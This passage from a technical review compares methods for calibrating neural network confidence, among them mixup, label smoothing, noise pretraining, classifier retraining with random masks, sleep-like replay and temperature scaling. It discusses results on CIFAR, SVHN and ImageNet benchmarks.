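Mixup helped more under distribution shift than on ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, it raised ECE slightly on ordinary images but more than halved it on corrupted ones, probably because the shift offset the lower confidence of the mixup-trained model.

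The sketches are an extreme case, with error rates between 82% and 92%. Label smoothing had the worst ECE on ordinary Tiny-ImageNet photographs and the best on sketches. AugMix made fewer errors on sketches than the network trained without noise, but its ECE was more than twice as high. Across all methods, the rank correlation (tau) between ECE on photographs and on sketches was −0.397, so methods that were better calibrated on photographs tended to be worse calibrated on sketches.

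Roschewitz and colleagues found that combining label smoothing with a confidence penalty worked best under shift. In networks trained from scratch, before any later correction, this combination had the lowest ECE in seven of their eight tasks. Accuracy was similar across training losses, so the advantage came from better confidence estimates rather than fewer errors.

### Combining noises

Ferianc and colleagues then combined the two or three best methods for each kind of task. They either kept each method's own settings or tuned the settings together, again with 50 trials. The table shows the average change in rank compared with no noise, where lower is better.

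| Combination | Ordinary test data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Two noises, own settings | −4.75 | −5.24 |
| Three noises, own settings | −3.69 | −4.43 |
| Two noises, tuned together | −4.34 | −5.00 |
| Three noises, tuned together | −3.30 | −2.59 |

Combining two types of noise worked better than combining three in every comparison. Tuning the combined noises together didn't help on average, probably because 50 trials are too few for so many settings. The best pair for images was AugMix with crops and flips. Adding dropout to that pair on Tiny-ImageNet, using each method's own settings, left the error rate at about 37% but raised ECE from 0.040 to 0.131.

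These results somewhat favour combinations, because Ferianc and colleagues chose the methods to combine by their results on the same test sets.

The CIFAR-100 results also show that ECE alone is a poor guide to a network's overall quality. Combining AugMix with crops and flips cut the error rate from 44.7% to 24.7% and test cross-entropy from 1.85 to 0.97, yet ECE rose slightly, from 0.058 to 0.062.

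### Why mixup and label smoothing did worse than in earlier studies

Mixup and label smoothing generally improved accuracy on images but not calibration, although earlier studies had found large reductions in ECE. Much of the disagreement comes from how overconfident the networks were without noise. On SVHN, the ECE without noise was 80% of the error rate, and both methods lowered it. On CIFAR-10, it was only 33%, and both methods raised ECE.

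Ferianc and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with settings tuned on SVHN, which left the network without noise more overconfident.

| Source of settings | ECE, no noise | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| Borrowed from SVHN | 0.098 | 0.017 |

The smoothing strength may also have differed between the two rows, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But it shows that label smoothing can look excellent or harmful on the same dataset, depending on how well the researchers tuned the baseline.

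Keeping the baseline's weight decay probably also put these methods at a disadvantage. Ferianc and colleagues chose it for a network without noise, and weight decay already lowers confidence. Adding soft labels can lower it too far. A practitioner adding noise to an existing model would face the same problem, but the comparison doesn't show what label smoothing could achieve with weaker weight decay.

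Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, found the same kind of overshoot. They trained a very deep network, PyramidNet-200, on CIFAR-100 and used crops and flips in every run in the table except the last. CutMix replaces part of one image with a patch from another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

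| Training | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 16.5% | 0.080 |
| With label smoothing | 16.7% | 0.025 |
| With mixup | 15.6% | 0.079 |
| With mixup and label smoothing | 15.9% | 0.152 |
| With CutMix | 14.2% | 0.049 |
| With CutMix and label smoothing | 15.6% | 0.079 |
| With Gaussian pixel noise | 19.5% | 0.098 |
| No crops or flips | 21.8% | 0.080 |

Label smoothing worked well alone but made calibration worse when added to mixup or CutMix. Chun and colleagues attribute this to underconfidence, since mixup and CutMix already soften the labels.

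The two studies' baselines on CIFAR-100 also differed greatly. ECE was 49% of the error rate for Chun and colleagues' baseline but only 13% for Ferianc and colleagues', which had no augmentation and made far more errors. Label smoothing lowered ECE from 0.080 to 0.025 in the first study and raised it from 0.058 to 0.216 in the second.

*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) confirms that stronger mixing can greatly increase calibration error. One of its mixup networks was 95.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 but had an ECE of 0.140. Overconfidence alone cannot raise ECE above the error rate, which was 0.044, so the network must have been underconfident.

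Equal tuning doesn't guarantee that each method was well tuned. Label smoothing raised test cross-entropy on Tiny-ImageNet from 2.80 to 3.25, even though Ferianc and colleagues selected settings by validation cross-entropy and allowed strengths down to zero. A strength near zero would have roughly matched the baseline, so the search evidently missed better settings. Cross-entropy also depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a different strength might have given a lower ECE.

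With only three seeds, small differences in ECE mean little. Mixup's ECE of 0.054 on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.030, so it can't be distinguished from the baseline's 0.040. AugMix's improvements on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet are much larger than the variation between seeds.

### Is augmentation noise or more data?

The best methods for images (AugMix, and crops and flips) are forms of data augmentation, and whether they count as noise is debatable. Opperman and colleagues list augmentation and noise injection separately, but they put mixup under augmentation and label smoothing under noise.

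Randomness alone can't explain the benefit of crops and flips. Gaussian pixel noise is just as random as cropping, yet it barely changed error or ECE on CIFAR-10, and it made both worse in the experiments by Chun and colleagues. Crops and flips add the information that shifting or mirroring an object doesn't change its class.

*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) measures how many additional real examples would give the same improvement as an augmentation. It also finds that applying augmentations at random increases gradient noise and leads training to different solutions, so augmentation also has some of the effects of noise. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) argues that augmentation improves performance on new data without reducing the network's effective capacity, while methods such as dropout and weight decay do reduce it.

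However, more accurate networks aren't always better calibrated. In experiments by Chun and colleagues, crops and flips cut the error rate by more than 5 percentage points but left ECE at 0.080. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence rose by as much as its accuracy.

Calibration can also improve while a network gets slightly worse at telling classes apart. In *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, May, Caton and Dondio (2026) applied four methods to part of a set of skin photographs: mixup, CutMix, and two that apply random image operations, RandAugment and TrivialAugment. All four lowered ECE in both networks tested, from 0.050 to between 0.018 and 0.026 in the smaller network and from 0.021 to between 0.017 and 0.020 in the larger one. In six of the eight cases, however, the network became slightly worse at ranking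 melanomas above harmless lesions, so the better calibration didn't come from better recognition of melanoma. May and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between seeds, so the small differences in the larger network may be chance.

Researchers can partly control for the extra data. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) describes a calibration method that adds generated images to the training set. In one comparison, every method processes the same number of images per epoch. With two generated images for each original, the method then takes a third as many training steps per epoch as it otherwise would. This control equalises the amount of training, but the generated images still add variety that the original dataset lacks.

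## Noise before or after training on the data

The experiments so far applied noise while a network was learning from its data. Noise can also be applied before the network has seen any data or after it has finished learning. The most prominent proposal of this kind is *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026.

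Cheon and Paik work at KAIST, a university in South Korea. The details here come from the March 2025 version of their preprint, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024), and from the university's announcement, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (KAIST, 2026). The journal article may contain further results. The idea of pretraining with noise comes from the developing brain, where neurons are active before birth, before the senses deliver any information.

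### Training on random inputs with unrelated labels

Cheon and Paik take a randomly initialised network and train it on noise as follows:

1. Generate a batch of random images the same size as the real photographs, drawing every value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Give each image a random label, with all classes equally likely.
3. Take an ordinary training step to reduce the loss on this batch.
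4. Replace the images and labels with new random ones and repeat.

They then train the network on real photographs in the usual way.

The random labels are independent of the images, so accuracy stays at chance, 1/K for K classes. The loss still falls because the network can become less confident. For each image, the average loss over the random labels is the average of −ln p_k over the K classes. It is lowest when every class has probability 1/K, where it equals ln K, or 2.30 for ten classes.

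An untrained network does not start at this minimum, because its random weights give the classes different logits. Let d_k be the logit of class k minus the mean of all K logits. The average loss is then

ln(sum over k of e^(d_k)) ≈ ln K + half the average of d_k².

If the logits are independent and have a small standard deviation s, the average of d_k² is s²(1 − 1/K). The loss therefore starts about (s²/2)(1 − 1/K) above its minimum. For ten classes, that is 0.45 at s = 1 and 0.0045 at s = 0.1.

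A logit spread of about s = 1 is realistic, since the usual random weights give this spread in a network with batch normalisation before each ReLU. Ten random logits with this spread typically give a confidence of about 0.3, although the network is right only 10% of the time. At s = 0.1, confidence is about 0.12. On average, each step of noise training lowers the logits of classes with a predicted probability above 1/K and raises the others, so the differences between logits shrink.

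Cheon and Paik confirmed this in a network with two inputs, ten hidden units and two classes. Before noise training, its confidence varied arbitrarily across the input space and was high in places. Afterwards, it was close to 0.5 almost everywhere. In a ten-class network, noise training also brought confidence on real photographs close to chance, although the network had not yet been trained on any. At that stage the network is well calibrated but cannot classify photographs, so noise training is useful only if the benefit lasts once the network is trained on them.

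### Calibration after learning from photographs

Cheon and Paik trained ReLU networks of two to six layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer, on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each condition, they trained ten networks with noise pretraining and ten without it. Both groups used batch normalisation, weight decay and the Adam optimiser.

Without noise pretraining, ECE was higher for deeper networks and smaller training sets. Noise pretraining lowered ECE across the depths and dataset sizes tested, especially for deep networks trained on few images. It also raised accuracy and lowered test loss. In the main comparison, networks trained only on photographs were overconfident on average, while the pretrained networks' average confidence did not differ significantly from their accuracy (P = 0.131).

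The preprint reports significance tests for ECE in its text but shows the ECE values only in plots. The difference in ECE had a P value below 0.001. With ten networks in each group, that means the pretrained network had the lower ECE in at least 90 of the 100 possible pairings. The effect was very consistent, but the test does not measure its size.

Higher accuracy could explain part of the improvement, so Cheon and Paik also compared networks at points in training where their accuracy was equal. The pretrained network still had lower ECE. It also had lower ECE when they compared fully trained networks after the same number of epochs.

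Neither comparison holds everything else constant. At equal accuracy, the pretrained network may have had less training on the photographs, since its test loss fell faster, and confidence is usually lower earlier in training. At equal epochs, the pretrained network is more accurate. Together, the results make it unlikely that accuracy alone explains the improvement, but they do not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

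Noise pretraining also helped with unfamiliar images. Cheon and Paik trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and then tested them on SVHN photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The pretrained networks were less confident about these images, and their confidence was a better guide to whether an image came from SVHN or CIFAR-10. A uniform reduction in confidence would not improve that, so this is some evidence that pretraining changed more than the overall level of confidence, although higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 may have contributed to the improvement.

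### Initial guessing bias

An untrained network can also favour some classes over others. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) analysed this effect mathematically and found it in several kinds of network, including ResNets and Vision Transformers. In one example, an untrained convolutional network with ReLU units usually assigned nearly all photographs of cats and dogs to the same class. The favoured class depended on the random weights.

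The bias arises because ReLU never outputs a negative value. Each hidden unit therefore has a positive average activation, and the random output weights turn these averages into a different constant offset for each class's logit. If the offsets differ more than the logits vary from image to image, the network predicts the same class almost every time.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for very wide networks with normally distributed inputs and no batch normalisation. The constant offset accounts for 32% of each logit's variance with one hidden layer and 60% with three. A two-class network with an offset difference of one standard deviation then assigns about 75% of inputs to one class if it has one hidden layer, and about 89% if it has three. This agrees with the finding by Francazi and colleagues that depth amplifies the bias but does not create it. They also found that max pooling,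 which keeps only the largest activation in each small area, increases the bias, while adding an offset to ReLU can greatly reduce it.

A network can be biased towards one class without being overconfident, for example by labelling every image "dog" with a confidence of only 0.51. Both problems come from random differences between logits, and Cheon and Paik found that noise training reduced both.

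Training has to remove the bias before a network can be accurate. On a dataset with equally common classes,

accuracy ≤ 1 − (largest share of predictions given to one class − 1/K).

A ten-class network that gives 60% of images the same label can therefore be at most 50% accurate. When Francazi and colleagues trained an MLP-Mixer to tell cats from dogs, a stronger initial bias took longer to disappear. It did eventually disappear, which suggests that a poor start may matter mainly when training is short.

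### Is random initialisation a cause of overconfidence?

Besides saying that noise pretraining works, Cheon and Paik call random initialisation "a fundamental cause of miscalibration" in their conference abstract, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Network Initialization via Pretraining with Random Noise* (2025). They call it "a key factor" in the preprint, and KAIST says it "may be a fundamental cause".

If some of the randomness in the starting logits survives training, it will make a network overconfident. Suppose a two-class network has correctly learned that one class has a probability of 73.1%, which corresponds to a logit difference of 1. Leftover randomness adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability, so the difference becomes 3 or −1. Average confidence rises from 73.1% to 84.2%, but accuracy falls from 73.1% to 50% because the network now picks the less likely class half the time.

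Learning soon removes such differences on the training images. In a two-class problem where the margin m grows at the rate of the gradient, 1/(1 + e^m), the quantity m + e^m increases by 1 per unit of time, so the margin becomes large with continued training whatever its starting value. If one example starts with a margin of 0 and another with a margin of 2, the second margin is only 6.02 when the first reaches 6.

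More of the initial randomness can remain in the network's responses to new images. In plain gradient descent, each update to a first-layer unit's weights is a weighted sum of training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so training on 1,000 images leaves at least 2,072 directions in which the first layer keeps its initial random weights. A new photograph usually has some component in those directions, to which the network's response is still partly random. Noise images have components in every direction, so noise pretraining could reduce this response. The argument is only approximate for the networks that Cheon and Paik trained, because Adam and weight decay also change weights in directions that plain gradient descent would leave unchanged.

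This would help explain why noise pretraining had the largest effect with small training sets. It can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was still significant with 32,000 images, which are enough to cover all 3,072 directions.

Results from longer training runs on larger datasets are evidence against the starting weights as the main cause of overconfidence. Carrell and colleagues, Kallel and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues all observed networks whose ECE was low early in training and then rose. Any overconfidence from the random weights had mostly gone by that point, so the later rise needs a different explanation, such as margin growth. In addition, nearly all networks start from random weights, including those that end up well calibrated. Random initialisation may well contribute to overconfidence when data are scarce or training is short, but it probably explains little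 of the overconfidence in large networks trained for hundreds of epochs.

### Simpler ways to start at chance

If noise pretraining helps only by lowering the network's initial confidence, other methods can get the same result with less computation. Setting the last layer's weights and offsets to zero gives each of the K classes a probability of exactly 1/K for every input. The network can still learn, because the last layer gets a gradient at the first step and the earlier layers get one from the second step onwards. Multiplying the last layer's random weights by 0.1 has nearly the same effect.

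The preprint compares noise pretraining with ordinary initialisation but includes neither of these controls, so it leaves open whether the noise itself is necessary.

Noise pretraining may do more than zeroing the last layer, because it can also change the hidden layers. Zeroing leaves the hidden layers random, so random responses to new images can return as the last layer's weights grow. Noise pretraining also gives weight decay more time to act, and weight decay improves calibration by itself. A useful experiment would compare noise pretraining, a zeroed last layer and an equal period of weight decay without noise, and would train each network until it fitted almost all its training images.

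Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used relatively simple tasks and small networks and did not validate the method in real applications or on benchmarks. They still expect it to work for any model that outputs probabilities, including large language models. But the method can only help if the random starting weights still affect the model's confidence at the end of training, which is least certain for models that train for a long time on a lot of data.

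### Other evidence on starting weights

Starting weights can affect a network's final calibration when they come from earlier training on real data. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch. On every dataset, pretraining at least halved the root-mean-square calibration error, a measure similar to ECE that gives more weight to large gaps. Pretraining gives a network useful features as well as a different initial confidence, so the result doesn't show that random noise would do the same.

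Pretraining can also make calibration deteriorate faster, even when it helps in another respect. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) examines models of atomic systems that estimate their own errors. Some were pretrained on less precise data before training on high-quality data, and others used only the high-quality data. Calibration here means that estimated errors match actual errors in size. On two sets of unfamiliar test data, the pretrained models' calibration error for the uncertainty attributed to noise in the data reached about 80 and 200 within the first 100 epochs of training on the high-quality data. Without pretraining, it was about 14 and 70 after 300 epochs. The pretrained models were nevertheless better at ranking predictions by their likely error. These models are only loosely comparable to image classifiers.

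Noise can also change how fast a network learns. In *Target Noise*, Wang and Alkhalifah (2026) trained networks for 200 to 1,000 steps to reproduce random noise before giving them an image to reconstruct. After 50 steps on the image, the pretrained networks had recovered more fine detail than networks that started from ordinary random weights.

To explain this, Wang and Alkhalifah analysed the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another. Noise pretraining greatly weakened the kernel's strong bias towards broad, smooth patterns. It therefore changed how the network learned, which zeroing the last layer alone would not necessarily do.

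When the task was to remove noise from an image, the pretrained network reached its best result sooner, but it then began to reproduce the noise, and the quality of its output declined after about 1,500 steps. These tasks involve no class probabilities, and the networks learned to reproduce a noise pattern instead of ignoring random labels. Still, if noise pretraining made a classifier fit its training images faster, it could also make the classifier overconfident sooner.

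### Retraining the classifier under random masks

Other methods add noise after ordinary training. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, keep the trained network's features and retrain only the final classifier. Their method, MaC-Cal, works like this:

1. Train the whole network as usual, then freeze every layer except the last.
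2. Replace the last layer with two small layers that have new random weights.
3. Train these layers for 40 more epochs, with random masks that switch off some of their connections.
4. After each epoch, adjust the share of connections that the masks leave on.

The masks start by leaving on half the connections. After each epoch, this share changes by

average training confidence − γ × training accuracy,

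where γ is a chosen number below 1. A limit on the size of the change tightens from 0.1 to 0.001 over the 40 epochs. The finished network uses all its connections, so it needs no averaging over random masks.

On CIFAR-100, MaC-Cal lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 0.179 to 0.014. It added about 5% to the training time of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Ni and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. Their table of the results appears to describe DenseNet-121, since its first and last rows match their other results for that network.

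| Parts added so far | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 0.037 | 78.0% | 0.160 |
| Retraining with random masks | 94.7% | 0.035 | 77.8% | 0.131 |
| No gradient for masked connections | 94.3% | 0.020 | 76.2% | 0.029 |
| Two new layers | 95.2% | 0.020 | 78.0% | 0.022 |
| Adjustable masks | 95.2% | 0.014 | 77.2% | 0.018 |
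| Shrinking limit on adjustments | 95.3% | 0.011 | 77.9% | 0.017 |

Random masks alone improved calibration only slightly. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 0.131 with the masks and 0.135 with TST, an existing method that retrains the classifier on frozen features without them. Most of the small improvement may therefore come from retraining rather than from the noise.

The largest improvement came from blocking gradients to the masked connections, but it is hard to explain. If a connection is off when the network computes its output, changing its weight doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient should already be zero. The earlier version may have applied the masks differently. Until that is clear, the improvement is not good evidence for any particular effect of random masking.

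Besides adding noise, the adjustment rule pushes average training confidence close to γ by continuing to change the masks after training accuracy is close to 100%. So γ is in effect a target confidence that someone has to choose, like the strength of label smoothing. Ni and colleagues found that a wide range of γ values improved calibration on CIFAR-100.

MaC-Cal barely improved networks' ability to recognise unfamiliar images. The average AUC for separating them from familiar ones rose from 0.881 to 0.889 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.787 to 0.791 for those trained on CIFAR-100. This and the almost unchanged accuracy suggest that the method mostly changes the level of confidence. Ni and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences in their results could be due to chance.

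### Sleep-like replay

In *Slumbering to Precision*, Delanois, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) describe a method inspired by sleep, when the brain reactivates patterns from earlier experience. The method, Sleep Replay Consolidation (SRC), changes the weights of a trained network's classification head, the fully connected layers at the end. During the sleep phase, each unit in the head is either on or off.

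1. The program switches the head's inputs on and off at random. Inputs that were more active on the training data come on more often.
2. The signals pass through the head, and a unit comes on when its accumulated input exceeds a threshold.
3. Whenever a unit comes on, the program strengthens its connections from units that are also on and weakens those from units that are off.
4. After 133 to 492 such steps, depending on the network, the program restores the ordinary activation function.

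The weight changes use no labels or stored training images. However, Delanois and colleagues chose settings such as the thresholds and the sizes of the weight changes by searching for the best accuracy on labelled validation data. They fitted their baseline, temperature scaling, on the same data. The table gives averages over ten trials.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SRC | ECE before | ECE after SRC | ECE after temperature scaling |
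|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 84.8% | 0.062 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 55.7% | 55.6% | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 71.6% | 71.5% | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 77.7% | 77.6% | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 with added layers, ImageNet | 76.6% | 75.9% | 0.079 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
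| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 69.7% | 60.1% | 0.062 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GoogLeNet with added layers, ImageNet | 68.3% | 68.2% | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

SRC barely improved calibration in the two standard ImageNet ResNets, whose heads have a single layer. It helped much more after Delanois and colleagues added two hidden layers to the head of the ResNet-152. But those layers had raised ECE from 0.054 to 0.079, so part of the improvement only reversed that increase.

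GoogLeNet also has a single-layer head, and SRC lowered its ECE but reduced its accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. Test cross-entropy rose from 1.28 to 1.96, so the network's probabilities became much worse overall even though ECE fell. Temperature scaling gave a lower cross-entropy than SRC on all eight networks. The Brier scores don't help with this comparison because most of the reported values are above 2, the maximum under the stated formula.

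Delanois and colleagues examined how SRC had changed the CIFAR-100 network. Most weights in the head had decreased. The largest activations fell from about 8 to 5.5, and for most images the share of non-zero activations fell from 82–90% to 67–81%. Smaller activations tend to produce smaller logits and so lower confidence.

SRC also raised confidence on some images, which temperature scaling can't do when it is correcting overconfidence. So the two methods treat individual images differently, but this doesn't show that SRC identifies the images on which the network should be more confident. If it did so reliably, it should have improved cross-entropy more than temperature scaling did, but on CIFAR-100 the improvement was 5.1% with SRC and 6.4% with temperature scaling.

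### A separate model trained on noise

Another option is to leave the trained network unchanged and train a second, smaller model to detect when the network's answers are uncertain. *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026) does this with a method called GUIDE. The method identifies the original network's most important internal features, then uses them to build a noise-based training sequence that teaches the added model when to express uncertainty and how much.

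The added model uses evidential learning, in which a network estimates an amount of evidence for each class. In the usual version, the probability of a class is

(evidence for the class + 1)/(total evidence + K).

With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets a probability of 0.1. If one class has 90 units of evidence and the others have none, its probability is 0.91. The model therefore assigns chance-level probabilities when nothing in the input is familiar. Cheon and Paik try to create the same state before training, but GUIDE trains this response after the original network has learned its task, so later training on the data cannot erase it.

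Barker and colleagues report improvements of about 77% in detecting unfamiliar inputs and about 80% in detecting adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. Performance on familiar data did not decline. Better detection does not necessarily mean better calibration on familiar inputs.

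## Temperature scaling, and what training noise adds to it

Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's confidence with a single number, without retraining the network. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that it works well on modern classifiers, and it has been the standard correction since. Because it takes very little computation, training noise is only worth using for calibration if it improves on temperature scaling alone.

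### How the method works

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on held-out labelled examples and store the logits.
3. Find the number T, the temperature, that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those examples when all logits are divided by T.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by the same T.

For the logits (4, 1, 0), confidence is 0.936 at T = 1. At T = 2 the logits become (2, 0.5, 0), and confidence falls to 0.736. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes and accuracy don't change.

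Finding T is easy. With b = 1/T, the loss on an example with true class y is

ln(sum over k of e^(b × z_k)) − b × z_y.

The first term is convex in b and the second is linear, so the total loss is convex and any local minimum is global. At the best b, the average logit of the true class equals the average expected logit under the scaled probabilities. Suppose ten held-out images all have the logits (4, 1, 0), and the true class is the first for seven of them, the second for two and the third for one. The average logit of the true class is 3.0, and the expected logit equals this at T = 2.2. The scaled probabilities are then 0.705, 0.181 and 0.115, close to the true frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

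With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has a single significant competing class, with a logit 1 below the largest, and another has nine competing classes, each with a logit 4 below the largest. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.86. At T = 2 they become 0.62 and 0.45, so the first image now has the higher confidence.

Berta and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that one temperature can remove the whole calibration error in a simple case. Suppose two classes are equally common, and let z be the logit of the first class minus the logit of the second. If z is normally distributed with variance v in both classes, and its mean is m for the first class and −m for the second, then by Bayes' rule the correct log-odds of the first class are 2mz/v. Dividing z by a temperature of T = v/(2m) gives exactly these log-odds.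 For example, if m = 8 and v = 32, T = 2 makes every probability correct. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an offset.

### From one temperature to many parameters

Guo and colleagues reported these results with 15 bins.

| Dataset and network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 with stochastic depth | 0.041 | 0.006 |
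| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 with stochastic depth | 0.127 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.063 | 0.020 |

On CIFAR-100, the advantage of stochastic depth shrank from almost 0.04 to 0.003. Its remaining benefit was mostly in accuracy and cross-entropy.

Later methods add parameters. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling lets every logit affect every class. For K classes this takes K × (K + 1) parameters, or 10,100 for 100 classes, so it easily overfits the held-out data. Structured matrix scaling uses the same parameters but penalises them according to the number of classes and held-out examples. Ensemble temperature scaling averages the scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and 1/K, using fitted weights.

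In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues compared these and many other methods in almost 2,000 experiments and ranked them by how much each lowered the Brier score. A correction applied to the outputs can't add information about the true class, so any improvement in a proper loss such as the Brier score must come from better calibration, and any loss of refinement counts against the method.

On 20 vision experiments with several classes, structured matrix scaling beat about 95% of the other methods on average. It was left out of the ImageNet comparison because it would have needed about a million parameters. Ensemble temperature scaling beat nearly every other method there, and plain temperature scaling came third.

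The improvements are smaller than the rankings suggest. On 13 two-class vision experiments, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.028 on average, and Platt scaling, which adds an offset, lowered it by 0.034. A method that averages over many ways of binning the predictions reduced ECE the most, by 0.040, but lowered the Brier score by only 0.007. On multiclass tabular tasks with recent models, temperature scaling left the average Brier score almost unchanged because there was little miscalibration to correct.

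### Label smoothing after correction

Müller and colleagues had already found that an ordinary network with temperature scaling was slightly better calibrated than a label-smoothed network without it. But practitioners can use both methods, so it is more useful to compare an ordinary network with a noise-trained one after applying temperature scaling to each.

Wang, Feng and Zhang made this comparison in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), using a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and an eight-layer convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a set of news texts. They trained the networks with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the absolute size of the logits, with five runs of each, and fitted a temperature to every network on validation data.

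| Dataset | Cross-entropy: before | after | Label smoothing: before | after | Focal loss: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.208 | 0.031 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Before correction, ordinary training had the highest ECE on every dataset. After correction, it beat label smoothing on three datasets and tied on CIFAR-100, and it beat focal loss on all four, though only slightly on SVHN. Only the logit penalty clearly beat ordinary training, with an ECE of 0.027 on 20 Newsgroups. Label smoothing changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case, so no large accuracy gain offset its worse calibration.

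Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each regularisation method that gave the lowest ECE on the test data before any correction. This may have put the regularised networks at a disadvantage after correction, because a weaker setting might have been easier to correct. Their other results suggest that the choice of strength matters little for the comparison with ordinary training. When they used the best possible temperature at every epoch, stronger smoothing gave a higher ECE, which also started rising earlier in training.

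### Why a smoothed network is harder to correct

A single temperature can fix an error that all predictions share, but it can't raise confidence on some images and lower it on others. The table compares two invented networks with the same accuracy on a two-class problem where half the images are easy and half are hard.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence, network A | Confidence, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
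| Easy | 99% | 0.99999 | 0.93 |
| Hard | 81% | 0.974 | 0.87 |

Network A is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.087. Dividing its logits by 2.5 corrects its confidence on both easy and hard images. Network B has a lower ECE of 0.06, and its average confidence already equals its accuracy. But correcting its confidence on each group would require multiplying its logits by 1.78 on easy images and by 0.76 on hard ones, which a single temperature can't do.

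The smoothed networks that Wang and colleagues trained resemble network B. On CIFAR-10, the fitted temperature was 2.51 for the ordinary network and 0.96 for the network trained with label smoothing. Scaling therefore changed almost nothing for the smoothed network, although its ECE was still 0.025. In the reliability diagram, it remained overconfident on the images where its confidence was lowest.

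To see whether label smoothing had erased the difference between easy and hard images, Wang and colleagues recorded when the network learned each training image, meaning the epoch after which it always classified that image correctly. Networks tend to learn hard images later. With ordinary training, the largest logits covered a wide range, and their distribution differed between images learned early and images learned late. With label smoothing, the largest logits of all images fell within a narrow range, and the distributions for early and late images overlapped heavily. This agrees with what Müller and colleagues saw in the last hidden layer and with the loss of ranking that Xia and colleagues measured.

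Wang and colleagues then tried making the network more overconfident on purpose. Their inverse focal loss,

−(1 + p)^γ × ln p,

gives extra weight to examples where the probability p of the true class is already high. It generally raised ECE before correction, as expected. After temperature scaling, however, the networks had a lower ECE than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ordinary training was better on SVHN, and mild focal loss was best on 20 Newsgroups. With a binning method in place of temperature scaling, there was no clear trend. So overconfidence itself isn't useful, but a loss can increase it and still preserve more of the information that a correction needs.

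### Mixup and overlapping classes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to mixup in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*. They found that networks trained with mixup were usually harder to calibrate after training than those trained without it. Mathematically, mixup combines a fixed transformation, which pulls every example and label towards the average, with random perturbations around the result. They attributed the difficulty to the transformation, because it penalises confidence. If they are right, the random perturbations don't cause the problem. Their remedy recovers the outputs for the original images from the outputs for blended images, so the network can train on the original hard labels.

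Chidambaram and Ge reach a more favourable conclusion about mixup in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023). They study classes that overlap, meaning that the same kind of input can belong to more than one class. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data closely, temperature scaling works less well as the overlap increases. With many classes, it can be no better than random guessing. They also prove that a modified form of mixup can give good calibration in such cases.

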